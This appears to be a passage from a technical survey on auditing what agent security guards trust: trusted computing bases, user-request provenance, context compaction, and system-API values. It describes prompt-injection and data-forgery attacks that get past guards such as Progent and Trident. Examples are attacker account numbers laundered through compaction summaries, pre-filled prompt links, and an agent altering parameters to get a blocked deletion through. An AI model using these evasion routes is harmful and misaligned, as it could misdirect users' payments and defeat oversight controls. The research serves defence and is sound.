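Trident instead limits what a model can pass on. The model that reads untrusted text can show the planner only answers from a fixed set, such as yes or no, and the guard charges the size of each answer in bits to a budget β. A second budget, σ, covers signals that an attacker can trigger, such as failed queries. If the trusted inputs and the models' randomness stay fixed, an attacker can choose among at most

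2^(β+σ)

observable courses of events. With a total of three bits, that is eight.

The inventory should record how many values a model can return. An intent extractor that picks one of four policies limits a manipulator to those four, while an extractor that returns an email address in free text lets them supply any address. A small number of options doesn't guarantee safety, because one of the four policies may be far too permissive.

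NIST's *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo et al., 2014) focuses on attribute values. Under ABAC, a system grants or denies a request by applying a policy to attributes of the subject making the request, attributes of the object requested, and environmental conditions. For example, a rule might let all nurse practitioners in cardiology view heart patients' records. When a nurse changes department, her access changes without anyone editing the rule. Anyone who can edit the department field can therefore change her access, so an audit needs to identify who can edit it.

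Sorting a guard's inputs into subject, object and environment helps an auditor notice types missing from the inventory. The 2014 guide also suggests scoring attributes by the authority behind them, their freshness, and how often someone validates them. But two of its assumptions fit agents poorly. It assumes that subjects have trusted identities, which don't prevent the confused-deputy problem. It also treats environment conditions as independent of the subject, but an agent with calendar access can create the free slot that its guard checks for.

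The 2019 guide divides attribute quality into five headings. Preparation covers which attributes exist and who supplies them, veracity covers their correctness, and security covers their protection in storage and transit. Readiness covers how often values refresh and what happens when a source is unreachable. Management includes logs and reviews. Hu and colleagues point out that a wrong value has the same effect whether it comes from complacency, error, delay or malice, so an inventory should cover careless writers as well as hostile ones. They also describe an Attribute Practice Statement, which lists the attributes in use and may name the authoritative source for each. An organization that already has one has completed much of the first two steps.

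A language model causes the most trouble under the heading of veracity. In the guide, attribute values come from people, formulas (as with a credit score), or systems such as clocks. A value that a model extracts from text resembles a calculated one, but there is no formula to check. Testing the extractor on ordinary requests gives an error rate, but that rate is weak evidence of how it handles inputs designed by an attacker. The guide also suggests cryptographically binding attributes to objects to reveal improper changes. This would prove that nobody altered the value after extraction, but not that the model extracted it correctly.

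### What recent designs declare trusted

Designers who declare a trusted computing base have already done part of the inventory. Six designs from 2026 define that base differently, partly because their guards sit at different points.

FORGE and AGATE (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) both intercept tool calls inside the agent's software, and AGATE checks both who authorized an action and where its data came from. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) places a proxy between the agent and a company's data services, where it can filter requests and replies. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) places its guard even farther from the agent, where it watches the file and network operations that leave a virtual machine containing the agent. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a complete runtime for agents that acquire new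 tools as they work.

| Design | Declared trusted | Declared untrusted or outside the base | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, by Palumbo and colleagues | Interception code, provenance tracking, monitor | Agents, external content and whatever derives from it | The facts given to the policy are faithful, and the policy matches the user's intent |
| Tool-boundary proxy, by Millstone and colleagues | Platform, proxy, connector, data policy owner, backend | Model, prompt, returned text, arguments the agent writes | Every relevant call goes through the proxy |
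| AGATE, by Zhang and colleagues | Decision code, adapters, operator's declarations, stored approvals and evidence, the host functions these need | Model's claims, tool descriptions, returned content, messages from other agents | The host reports approvals truthfully and applies the verdicts |
| Kairos, by Hempel and colleagues | Isolation layer, monitor, host | Agent, its model, the model or person who decides unclear cases | The model provider does not collude with the attacker |
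| Agent libOS, by Zhang | Runtime, human approver, tool providers, Python interpreter, storage, operating system | Model output, skills, generated code, repository contents | Each provider behaves as its declared role requires |
| *Trident* | Monitor, approval gateway, administrator's root policy | All three language models | Tools honestly report fields declared trusted, and no attacker can write to sources declared trusted |

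Before comparing two designs, an auditor should bring their lists of trusted components to the same level of detail, because a short list doesn't make a design safer. Zhang's list is the longest because it includes components down to the Python interpreter, plus the graphical interface when someone enables it. Trident's monitor also has to run on some operating system, but its list leaves that out.

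The last column lists what each guard still depends on after its designers have separated trusted inputs from untrusted ones. Trident lets an administrator declare the user's own calendar trusted if no attacker can write to it, but an attacker can write to Alice's. Millstone and colleagues' guard depends on the connector, which translates a tool call into the action, resource and fields that the rules use. If the connector leaves out a field, no rule can use it. The guard also reads "trusted external state", which needs its own rows in the inventory.

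The harness is the software that runs an agent and dispatches its tool calls. AGATE trusts only the parts of it on which the guard directly relies, but the paper acknowledges that excluding the rest "does not remove these dependencies". For example, AGATE can't observe the user's decision on some hosts, so it infers approval when a successful execution follows a pending request. This inference is sound only if the host never runs an unapproved request. The inventory would therefore list the host's behavior, rather than Alice's click, as the source of "Alice approved".

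Enforcement also depends on the host. AGATE uses the same decision code on three harnesses. In the evaluation, it could stop calls on DeepSeek Harness, but on OpenCode it could only record its findings, so a "deny" verdict there didn't block the call. The targeted tool received a call with the targeted recipient in all twelve business scenarios on OpenCode and in two on DeepSeek Harness, one of which involved a legitimate message. Zhang and colleagues caution that these counts don't measure attack success or isolate the benefit of blocking.

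The agent itself can influence some of the guard's inputs. AGATE judges where text came from by comparing it with fragments of earlier inputs, so the agent's wording affects the result. In one test, the guard blocked a request for permanent mailbox deletion, but the agent changed the parameters and a later call reached the simulated deletion tool. The check relied on copied data staying recognizable. Hempel and colleagues explicitly make a similar assumption for Kairos, that the agent may follow injected instructions completely but doesn't deliberately disguise values to hide their origin. If it does, Kairos still guarantees that every effect passes through the monitor, but not that the monitor decides correctly.

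### Pincer's third category

All six designs sort inputs by whether an attacker can influence them. Rathee and colleagues found that this division was not enough for Pincer, in which a language model called the digital twin decides whether a coding agent may open each file. The twin's trusted context is what the user has written and approved. The agent's request is untrusted because an attacker may control the agent, but without the request the twin can't identify the file it is deciding about.

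File names are the weak point. Suppose the collaborator from the earlier example names the planted file to look like a corrected tax return. If the user asks for a summary of their tax documents and the agent requests the file, a twin that reads the name may well agree that the task needs the file.

Pincer therefore replaces each part of a file path with a code computed using a secret key. The same folder name always gets the same code, so the twin can check whether the requested file is in a folder that earlier tax tasks used, but it can't read the word "tax". A hash without a key would be weaker because the hashes of common words are public and the model may have seen them in training.

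Rathee and colleagues call the coded paths "advantage-agnostic". For a decision procedure D and two contexts c₁ and c₂, they define the attacker's advantage as

Adv_D(c₁, c₂) = |Pr[D(c₁) = grant] − Pr[D(c₂) = grant]|

Coded context qualifies if, for any efficient D, replacing the original names with random strings before the coding would change the chance of a grant only negligibly, so that the attacker gains almost nothing from the meaning of a name.

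Some policies also depend on a file's contents, for example a ban on opening files that contain secrets. The twin therefore votes three times, and all three votes must be "grant". One vote uses only trusted context and coded paths. Another also uses the file's contents and the agent's stated reason. A third adds a policy that the twin drafted at the start of the task. Hostile text in a file can cause a "grant" in the vote that uses the file's contents, but it can't overturn a denial in the first vote. Rathee and colleagues call this property grant integrity. Its proof takes one step, because three grants must include a grant from the vote based only on trusted and coded context.

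Pincer was tested on synthetic histories of a software developer and a litigator. When an attack led the agent to request the forbidden file, Pincer granted access in 28.4% of the developer's cases and 8.1% of the litigator's, compared with 48.9% and 16.0% for the best competing guard in each. Pincer granted about 90% of legitimate requests, slightly fewer than the competing guards. Those guards used two to five times as many tokens as an unguarded agent, and Pincer used two to three times as many as they did.

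A failure rate of 28.4% is compatible with the theorem, which limits an attacker's influence but doesn't guarantee that the twin decides correctly. The twin's record also includes files it opened for earlier tasks, so one mistaken grant could become a precedent for the next. The draft policy isn't advantage-agnostic, because the twin writes it after seeing the real file names. Rathee and colleagues kept this design because drafting from real names instead of coded ones cut attack success from 40% to 20%. Untrusted information can improve decisions as well as harm them, which is a reason to restrict it rather than always discard it.

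### Whether a language model can belong to the trusted base

Pincer's trusted base includes the twin, its weights and the software that runs it. Christodorescu and colleagues argue against relying on such a component. They compare it to a no-execute bit (the hardware feature that stops a processor from running data as code) that works only with some probability, and ask whether anyone could build a defense on that. They add that nobody can prove a model will always enforce a policy. Models also represent text as continuous quantities, which helps attackers search for harmless-looking inputs that cause violations. Christodorescu and colleagues think provable defenses built on such a component are "perhaps impossible".

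The argument for using a language model in the guard is that some decisions require judging what the user meant, which fixed rules do badly. Hempel and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, where a strict version of Kairos that refused everything its rules didn't approve completed 42.7% of ordinary tasks. When a language model decided the unclear cases, completion rose to 85.1%, roughly the level of an unguarded agent. Attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time with the language model, compared with 47.0% without a guard, and any improvement from the strict version was within random variation. AGATE, which keeps language models out of its decisions, issued denials in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios.

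The disagreement is partly about the word "trusted". Under the NSA's definition, a model that makes access decisions is in the trusted base whether or not its designers put it there. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, counts the model's weights and system prompt as part of the trusted base and also calls the model an "untrusted code generator". These statements are compatible because security can depend on the weights being unaltered even if every output still needs checking.

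Declaring a trusted base for each guarantee is clearer. In Kairos, the model that decides unclear cases is "trusted to be benign, but not to be correct". It is outside the base for the guarantee that every effect passes the monitor, but it belongs in the base for the guarantee that the monitor releases only authorized effects, because its mistakes could break that guarantee.

Trident needs the same treatment, although its designers trust none of its language models. They prove that every executed call passes the administrator's root policy, but that policy has to be broad enough for every task in the company. In their example, it would let the agent share an event's attendee list with all staff. One of the models, the Policy-LLM, writes the tighter rules for the current task. If it writes them too broadly, the agent can share the list with all staff even though the theorem still holds. An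 auditor who wants assurance that the agent does only what Alice asked must therefore count the Policy-LLM as trusted.

It is safer to trust than Pincer's twin, because it reads no emails or files that a stranger could have written, and the root policy limits the damage from its mistakes. When a task starts, it reads only Alice's request, the root policy and the tool definitions, so an attacker has to falsify one of those to steer it.

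## Checking that the user's request was written by the user

Trident is one of many guards that derive a task's rules from the user's request, so whoever writes that request largely decides what the agent may do. These guards typically find the request by its position in the conversation, in a message labeled as the user's, and assume Alice wrote it. Usually she did, but she can also paste someone else's text there, and software can insert text without her involvement.

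### How a guard turns a request into permissions

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a guard whose policy lists the tool calls an agent may make. In its main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The policy generator uses this request to write a first policy that allows only a search for that email. The email contains instructions to summarize recent mail and post the summary to Slack. The generator then proposes a second policy that adds the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack.

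An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied, compares the two policies. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the new policy P′ only removes permissions and takes effect at once. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. An instruction planted in the mail might get the generator to propose allowing email to a stranger, but the solver would detect the expansion.

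The first policy can't be compared with an earlier one, so it is only as good as the request. Shi and colleagues assume that an attacker can control anything a tool returns, but that the user is benign and so "the user's input query is always benign". But a benign user can still send someone else's words. Most of the measured protection also depends on this assumption. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone cut attack success from 39.9% to 2.5%, and later updates brought it to 1.0%.

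*DRIFT* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) uses the request three times. Before the agent reads any outside data, a model called the Secure Planner lists the functions the task should need and their expected parameter values. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, this list catches a booking from London to New York. When the agent departs from the plan with a call that changes data or contacts a third party, a second model judges whether the call fits the request. A third model removes from tool results any instructions that conflict with the request. The paper describes the planning phase as having "no risk of injection attacks", which is true of attacks through tool results because no tool has run yet.

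*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a confirmation design for browser agents, states the narrower assumption that the attacker cannot modify the user's *typed* instruction. Users also paste text into their messages, and a guard that receives only the finished message can't distinguish pasted text from typed text.

### How other text gets into the user's position

Suppose Alice copies a paragraph from an email, types a comment under it and presses Enter. Her chat app may record which part she pasted, but the model usually receives one block of text. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, tested whether models could find the boundary themselves. They gave 20 models 300 messages, each with a request to edit a pasted text and, at the end, a casual remark from the user, such as one about sleeping badly. When only a line break separated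 the text from the remark, the models worked the remark into the edited text in 7.7% to 66.7% of cases, depending on the model.

Markers around the pasted text significantly reduced the error in 19 of the 20 models, while a blank line did not significantly reduce it in any. With markers, the error rate fell from 19.0% to 2.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32.0% to 11.7% for GPT-5.6-sol. These models mistook the user's words for pasted text, whereas an attacker wants pasted text to be mistaken for the user's words, and nobody was trying to deceive them. But a policy generator that reads an unmarked message also lacks markers showing which text was pasted.

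A link can also supply the user's message. Most major AI assistants accept web addresses that contain a prompt and enter it in the message box. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different promotional prompts from 31 companies, typically behind buttons labeled "Summarize with AI". The prompts combined a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, so the count includes attempts that may not have worked. The attempts relied on the assistant treating a click as if the user had written the message. A request-derived guard would have the same problem, because the instruction to save a memory would be part of the request.

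Security researchers at Varonis showed in *Reprompt* that an attacker could use a pre-filled prompt to start stealing personal data through Copilot Personal after the user clicked once on a genuine Microsoft link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in January 2026, and Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported no evidence that criminals had used it.

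The harness also adds text to the conversation as user messages. Claude Code loads a project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, into a user message at the start of a session, and the agent may be able to edit that file. When one Claude Code agent delegates work to another, it writes the second agent's first "user" message. smolagents, a framework for building agents, labels tool results as user messages by default. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) combined smolagents with Progent in 16 banking episodes containing planted instructions. All 16 Progent policies named the attacker's account, and the agent completed the attacker's action in 11 episodes.

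### What compaction does to the request

Most of the paper by Fei and colleagues is about summaries. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches that limit, the harness has a model summarize the earlier conversation, and the agent continues from the summary. This is called compaction. The summary mixes Alice's requests with the contents of documents and the agent's attempted actions.

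Claude Code inserts the summary as a user message. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also does this when it compacts locally. Fei and colleagues recorded 100 automatic compactions in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex. In all 1,108, the summary became the latest user message, from which a request-derived guard takes the request. The code of eight other harnesses, including Gemini CLI and LangChain, does the same.

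In one of their examples, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and one of the transactions contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent refuses the transfer because a question about spending doesn't authorize payments. The session is then compacted into a summary that lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. At the next request, the policy generator treats the summary as if the user had written it and allows exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

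Shi and colleagues could object that Progent's own integrations derive the policy once per session, so a later summary can't replace it. Fei and colleagues changed this to one policy per request, and the failure comes from that configuration. They made the change because, in sessions with two tasks and no attack, the agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 cases under a policy fixed at the start, compared with 41 of 60 when each request got its own. Monotonic confinement doesn't help here, because the policy for a new request starts afresh and the solver doesn't compare it with the old one.

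To test whether the summary's position mattered, they kept the attacks and conversations the same and changed only what the policy generator read. When it read only a follow-up asking the agent to continue, none of 30 policies gained a permission. When the summary was in the user's position, 21 of 30 gained one, and 16 named the attacker's account. The same summary labeled as a tool result changed none of 28 policies, so the generator was granting authority to text because it was labeled as the user's.

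The summary's wording also affects whether the policy names the attacker's account number or other identifier. Fei and colleagues collected summaries that had kept the identifier. The policy named it in 7 of the 230 cases where the summary contained a warning word such as "suspicious", and in 349 of the 536 cases where the summary didn't. Other differences between the summaries probably explain part of the gap, because adding one warning sentence to otherwise identical text had a smaller effect, reducing the number of policies that named the identifier from 92 of 150 to 58.

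Newer models add such warnings reliably when the planted text is an instruction. Two of OpenAI's models, gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5.5, marked 219 of the 220 instructions whose identifiers they kept. Better summarizers may still not solve the problem, because an attacker can plant text that isn't an instruction.

### The rent payment

Suppose Alice tells her agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice, written by an attacker, gives a different account number as fact but contains no instructions. After the session compacts, Alice asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

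Fei and colleagues had gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5.5 write 320 summaries of such sessions, using the compaction prompts from Claude Code and Codex. They then used two generators to derive policies and counted how many of the policies would have allowed a payment to the attacker's account.

| What the policy generator read | Generator: gpt-4o | Generator: gpt-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The summary | 290 of 320 (91%) | 189 of 320 (59%) |
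| The user's own messages | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

This case should have been easy for the guard because Alice had already named the payee. But the summaries listed the account number from the notice beside hers, and only about one in ten marked it as doubtful. When the attacker's account number appeared in an instruction instead, every summary that kept it included a warning, and no policy accepted it.

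An agent running on gpt-5.4-mini completed the transfer to the attacker in 33 of 80 sessions when the policy came from the summary. When the policy came from the user's own messages, the agent attempted the transfer 34 times, and the guard blocked every attempt.

These sessions were replays of a benchmark. Fei and colleagues also ran a few live sessions in Claude Code, with a notice that contained little more than a field for the rent account. The policies they derived from Claude Code's own summaries allowed the attacker's account in 4 of 5 sessions.

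### A limit on guards that read only text

A more careful summarizer or policy generator might seem to be the remedy, but Fei and colleagues proved a limit on what any such improvement can achieve. Take one record, such as a notice with an account number in it. Let P_L be the probability distribution of everything the models read when a legitimate source wrote the record, and P_A the distribution when an attacker wrote it. Let p_L and p_A be the probabilities that the resulting policy admits a payment to the account in the record. If nothing in the input besides the text itself indicates who wrote which part, then

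p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

Total variation (TV) distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if genuine and forged records are distributed identically and 1 if they can always be told apart. At a distance of 0.1, even the best possible judge, shown one record that is equally likely to be genuine or forged, would identify it correctly only 55% of the time.

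To prove the bound, let g(t) be the probability that the models admit the account given text t. The models receive only the text, so g is the same function whoever wrote the record. p_L and p_A are the averages of g over the two distributions, and the averages of a function between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than the total variation distance between the distributions. No smaller bound holds in general, because a guard that admits an account exactly when the text is more likely to be genuine attains this one.

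If the distance is 0.1 and Alice's guard admits 95% of genuine notices, it must also admit at least 0.95 − 0.10 = 85% of forged ones. To admit only 5% of forged notices, it would have to admit at most 15% of genuine ones. If an attacker perfectly copies the format and typical values of real notices, the distance falls to 0 and the guard admits both kinds equally often.

Forged instructions are easier to detect than forged data. Landlords' notices hardly ever contain orders addressed to an AI model, so a good summarizer can catch a forged notice that does. A false account number is harder to catch because it looks like a true one.

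Under the bound, a guard can still refuse every account number that comes from a notice. Alice wants this for the rent payment because she supplied the number herself. But the guard has to identify which words are hers, and it can no longer do this reliably from the summary. The theorem would not apply to a guard that had a trustworthy record of who wrote each message.

### What happens when the summary drops the account number

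Another way to protect Alice would be to keep account numbers out of summaries. If the attacker's number isn't in the text that the generator reads, the generator can name it only by guessing. Fei and colleagues bound the probability of a lucky guess by

ℓ² · 2⁻ʰ

Here ℓ is the maximum length of the policy in characters, and h is the min-entropy of the number in bits, so any single guess is right with probability at most 2⁻ʰ. A text of ℓ characters contains at most ℓ² different substrings, and each matches the number with at most that probability.

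For a policy of 2,000 characters and a random 16-digit account number, the bound is 2,000² × 10⁻¹⁶ = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 4 in 10 billion. The true probability is lower because only 1,985 of the substrings have exactly 16 characters. In the measurements, 918 summaries had dropped the attacker's identifier and none of the resulting policies named it, which agrees with the bound.

The bound assumes that the generator can't find the identifier elsewhere. If the attacker's identifier is the name of a malicious tool, for example, the generator can read it in the tool list.

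A policy can also admit the attacker's account without naming it, by allowing transfers to any recipient. This happened in 78 of 410 banking policies derived from summaries that had omitted the account. Fei and colleagues ran the agent under 80 policies that allowed the attacker's call in this way. The agent made the call in 26 episodes, each time after rereading the planted text to get the missing detail. An auditor who searches policies for unfamiliar account numbers should therefore also search for unrestricted recipients.

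### The witnessed-request gate

Fei and colleagues propose giving the agent and the policy generator different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, but the generator reads only the user's own messages, word for word. Three ordinary programs in the harness make sure that the generator receives the right messages.

1. When a message arrives from the user, the ingest program gives it the next number in the session. It then uses a secret key to compute a tag from the text, the number, the session and the origin. This tag, called a witness, is a message authentication code, which nobody can forge without the key. Summaries and ordinary tool results get no witness, though a deployer may designate some tools as trusted. Without witnesses, an attacker could insert a record that merely carries the user's label.
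2. At compaction, the packager copies every witnessed message unchanged and uses a second key to tag the whole list in order. Without this tag, an attacker could replay an old message or swap two of them, because each one would still have a valid witness.
3. Before the policy generator runs, the gate checks every witness and the tag on the list. It also compares the length of the list with the number of witnesses issued so far. If Alice wrote "cancel the payment" and an attacker removed that message before packaging, the remaining messages would be genuine and in order, but the list would be one short.
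4. If everything matches, the gate releases the messages to the generator. If any check fails, the guard installs an empty policy, which permits no calls.

An attacker who tampers with the records can therefore stop the agent from working but can't change what the policy permits. Fei and colleagues proved this assuming that the attacker can't reach the keys or the counters. An agent that runs code on the same machine might reach them, so the researchers recommend isolating the ingest program and the gate, for example in a sandbox.

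OpenAI has adopted a simpler rule in Codex. Since October 15, 2026, Guardian, the component that reviews the agent's actions, has attributed summaries to the assistant instead of the user. Fei and colleagues built a filter that follows this rule and compared it with their gate. Inside a single running program, the filter let through the same text as the gate in all 40 episodes. It failed when the records went through a file that the agent could write, because the agent could then write the label too. If the agent can't write to where the harness stores user messages, the authentication codes are unnecessary. An auditor should therefore find out where the session is stored and who can edit it.

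Fei and colleagues then reran 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes.

| Source of the policy | What the agent reads | Policies naming the attacker | Attacker actions completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| Latest message only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 19 |
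| Gate | User's messages only | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| Request, without compaction | Full conversation | 1 | 2 | 27 |

With the gate in place and the agent reading the summary, no attacker action succeeded, although zero in 40 is not enough to show that the true rate is very low. One attack succeeded when the agent read only the user's messages, but it had also succeeded without compaction. In a few episodes, the gate's policy would have let the attacker's call through because the user's request didn't specify the recipient.

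The second row, which uses no gate, also has no successful attacks. In these episodes, it was enough to label the summary as a tool result and derive the policy from the latest message, so they don't show that the gate is better than this simpler fix. The rent sessions do show this, because a policy derived only from the request to pay this month's rent left the recipient unrestricted every time, whereas the gate also passes on Alice's earlier message with the landlord's number.

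Fei and colleagues also attacked the gate directly in eight ways, including replaying, reordering and deleting messages, and tried each attack on 76 conversations. In all 608 trials, the policy generator received either exactly the user's messages or nothing.

### What the gate leaves exposed

The proof assumes that no channel with the user's authority carries text that an attacker can influence. Pasting breaks this assumption because Fei and colleagues count pasted text as the user's own. If Alice pastes the forged notice and adds "please pay this", the gate certifies the attacker's account number along with her request. A pre-filled prompt would also pass if the harness accepts it as an ordinary user message.

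The gate also doesn't help when Alice's request relies on a document for a value. If she writes "pay the rent to the account in the notice", her message is authentic, but the account number comes from the notice. A witness on her message doesn't show whether the notice is genuine, so the text-only bound applies again. The remedy is to authenticate the notice's source, for instance with signed tool outputs.

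An attacker can also exploit Progent's later updates. In 8 of 80 rent sessions, before any compaction, an update based on the notice added a payment to the attacker's account. Such an update is an expansion, so a person who reviewed it carefully would catch it at the approval step that Shi and colleagues describe. But the scripts supplied with Progent apply updates without approval.

### Telling typed text from pasted text

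Only the software that receives the keystrokes can record what the user pasted. In September 2026, Claude Code's chat box for the VS Code editor began marking pastes of more than 800 characters or two line breaks, so that the model can tell them from typed text. Panthi and colleagues point out that this threshold would leave 100 of their 300 test messages unmarked. An account number is also far too short to be marked. If Alice writes a message in another program and pastes it in, her own instruction and the material she quotes arrive as one paste. Messages from other programs, agents or dictation have no paste record.

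*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. It protects an agent's long-term memory and trusts only what the user has typed or confirmed. It assumes that an attacker controls everything the user pastes. When the agent passes a value to a sensitive tool, PerMIT compares it byte for byte with the typed and confirmed values. If there is no match, it shows the user the exact value and its source and asks for a decision. In the rent example, PerMIT would accept the number Alice typed but ask her about the one in the notice. Jiang and colleagues give a machine-checked proof in Lean that every value reaching a sensitive tool was either typed by the user or confirmed for that tool.

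PerMIT assumes an input channel that reliably separates typing from pasting but doesn't build one, so an auditor has to examine the chat app itself. PerMIT's approvals cover a value and a tool but not the purpose, so if Alice has typed two account numbers, the guard won't stop the agent from paying the wrong one. People also seldom type long numbers by hand. Alice would have to confirm her landlord's number even if she pasted it from her own address book, and if she gets such requests often, she may start approving them without reading.

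Other designs sign prompts. In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) sign each prompt together with its policy and a reference to the prompt it came from. When an agent derives a new prompt for part of a task, the new policy is the intersection of the parent's policy, the tool's and the organization's, so the new prompt can't gain permissions. This would limit the prompts that one agent writes for another. But the agent signs the first prompt with its own key, so the signature shows that the text hasn't changed since signing, not who wrote it. Rajagopalan and Rao report catching all the attacks they tried in six categories, none of which begins with a first prompt written by an outsider.

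*A2AS* (2025) computes a code for each prompt from its origin, content and metadata. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) signs separate parts of a prompt, which could in principle distinguish a pasted paragraph from the typed sentence below it. The chat app would first have to record where the pasted text ends.

The designs differ most clearly if Alice pastes a short forged notice and asks the agent to pay the account in it.

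| Design | What happens to the pasted account number |
|---|---|
| Claude Code's paste marking | A short notice gets no marker. A longer one does, and the model decides what to make of it |
| Witnessed-request gate, by Fei and colleagues | The policy generator receives the number as Alice's own words |
| Signed prompts, by Rajagopalan and Rao | The number becomes part of the signed first prompt, and the payment runs if Alice's permissions and the organization's rules allow it |
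| PerMIT, by Jiang and colleagues | The guard shows Alice the number and asks her to confirm it |

Of these designs, only PerMIT is certain to ask Alice about the number, and the payment then depends on whether she notices that it isn't her landlord's.

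## Checking what a system API vouches for

A guard could look up Alice's landlord in the bank's list of saved payees instead of asking her about each account number. Guards look up many values this way, including file dates, calendar entries and account names. Designers often call the system that supplies these values "authoritative", but that term combines three claims that each need different evidence.

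### Three claims in one word

Suppose a guard requests a value from a system. Let a be the answer the guard receives, r the value in the system's record, and w the actual value.

- **Origin:** a came from that system and not from an impostor.
- **Faithful reporting:** a = r.
- **Truth:** r = w.

The guard needs the API's answer, a, to equal the actual value, w. It does if the system reports its record faithfully and the record is true. The answer's origin matters because the guard usually has no other reason to think that a matches the record. An encrypted connection or a signature provides evidence of origin, and testing the system's software provides evidence of faithful reporting. Neither is much evidence that the record is true, which depends on who entered the value and how they knew it.

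A file's modification time shows the difference. The guard reads the stored time directly from the operating system, so there is rarely doubt about where it came from or whether it was reported faithfully. But on Linux and other Unix-like systems, a file's owner can set that time to any date. Programs that unpack archives or restore backups do this to keep files' original dates, so a document that Alice unpacked this morning may be dated three years ago. The temporary-file guard would accept that date, even with no attacker involved.

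These systems also store a change time, which the operating system sets from its own clock whenever a file's contents or attributes change. Ordinary programs can't choose it. A guard that measures age from the change time will sometimes block a harmless deletion, because changing the permissions on an old file makes it look new. But the guard won't treat a new file as old if the clock is right.

A calendar entry combines values from different writers. If an outsider sends Alice an invitation titled "Fire drill, unlock all doors", the calendar API correctly returns that title. The calendar service can vouch for the entry's existence and arrival time, and perhaps for which account sent it, but not for whether there will be a fire drill. The inventory should list an entry's title, start time and sender separately, because the outsider chose the title and the start time.

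### What agents did with a false booking

An experiment in *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) measured how far one false calendar entry can spread. A group of language-model agents used a shared calendar to prepare three meeting rooms, while the lobby followed a fixed program that ignored the calendar. A root planner delegated the work to other agents. The room agents switched real lamps and posted announcements, and an assistant answered six questions about the day's schedule.

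In each faulted run, the researchers altered one booking as an agent read it. In some runs the root planner received the false booking, which affected all three meeting rooms, and in others only one room's agent received it. The alteration happened between the calendar and the agent, so strictly speaking it broke faithful reporting, but an agent that reads the calendar once can't distinguish this from a false record.

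The researchers used six deployments, one of which combined two models. In every faulted run, the model that read the false booking adopted it.

| Deployment | Faulted runs that adopted the booking | Wrong actions after the alert, no containment | Wrong actions after the alert, with Airlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 80 of 80 | 60 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, GPT 6.1 sol, Gemini 4 and Opus 5.5 | All | 75 in 20 runs | 0 |
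| Opus 5.5 as planner, Qwen for the other agents | All | Not given | 0 |

This is weak evidence that the models were careless, because the calendar was their source for the schedule and a well-formed false booking looks like a real one. Stronger models did no better than the 27-billion-parameter one, so using a stronger model is unlikely to fix the problem. But when only one room's agent received the false booking, comparing its copy of the calendar with another agent's could have exposed the mismatch.

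A permission check wouldn't have helped either, because the room agents were allowed to switch the lamps. Airlock instead records which agent has read which output. When an alert identifies a false value, Airlock marks everything that used the value, then everything that used those results, and stops the resulting actions. Its simpler mode pauses every affected agent. When the original false value was a booking, this left all six of the users' questions unanswered. A more selective mode withdrew only the permission to switch lamps and post announcements, and the assistant still answered five of the six questions correctly.

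The zeros in the last column cover only what happened after an alert. The test harness sent Airlock that alert 20 seconds after the false reading and identified the wrong value. Airlock has no detector for false bookings, and its safety theorem assumes that the alert identifies the true source. In a separate test of 36 runs, Zhan and colleagues gave Airlock only a downstream symptom. Airlock and two variants of it ranked the symptom as the most likely source and the real source second every time. Containment that started from the symptom stopped the later wrong actions in 27 of the 36 runs, but not in those where the false value had also reached other branches. The tests also modeled accidental faults, so the results don't cover an attacker who tries to evade the tracing.

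### Event fields in GitHub Actions

GitHub publishes a list of values in its own system that developers should distrust. Its Actions service runs a project's automated tasks, called workflows, in response to events such as someone submitting a proposed change (a pull request). Each workflow receives values describing the event. These work like a context vector, because a workflow can test them before it runs a step.

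GitHub's *Script injections* tells developers to treat certain fields as potentially untrusted, typically those whose names end in title, body, message, label, name, page_name, email, ref, head_ref or default_branch. GitHub reports these fields accurately, but outsiders can write many of them. Whoever opens a pull request chooses its title, description and branch name. Branch names and email addresses are easy to overlook, but they can contain enough punctuation to form a command.

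To keep a workflow from running such text as code, GitHub's *Secure use* recommends passing the value to a program as an argument or storing it in an environment variable first. Neither method checks whether the text is true, so a workflow that looks for "reviewed by the security team" in the title will still accept that phrase if an outsider typed it.

The name of the triggering account, github.actor, is not among the listed endings, and an outsider can't simply type it in. GitHub's *Available contexts* defines it as the user who triggered the first run of the workflow. If someone else reruns the workflow, the new run still has the first user's privileges. Some projects' workflows check whether this account is Dependabot, a bot that proposes updates to the outside software a project uses, and if so give the change special treatment, such as merging it automatically.

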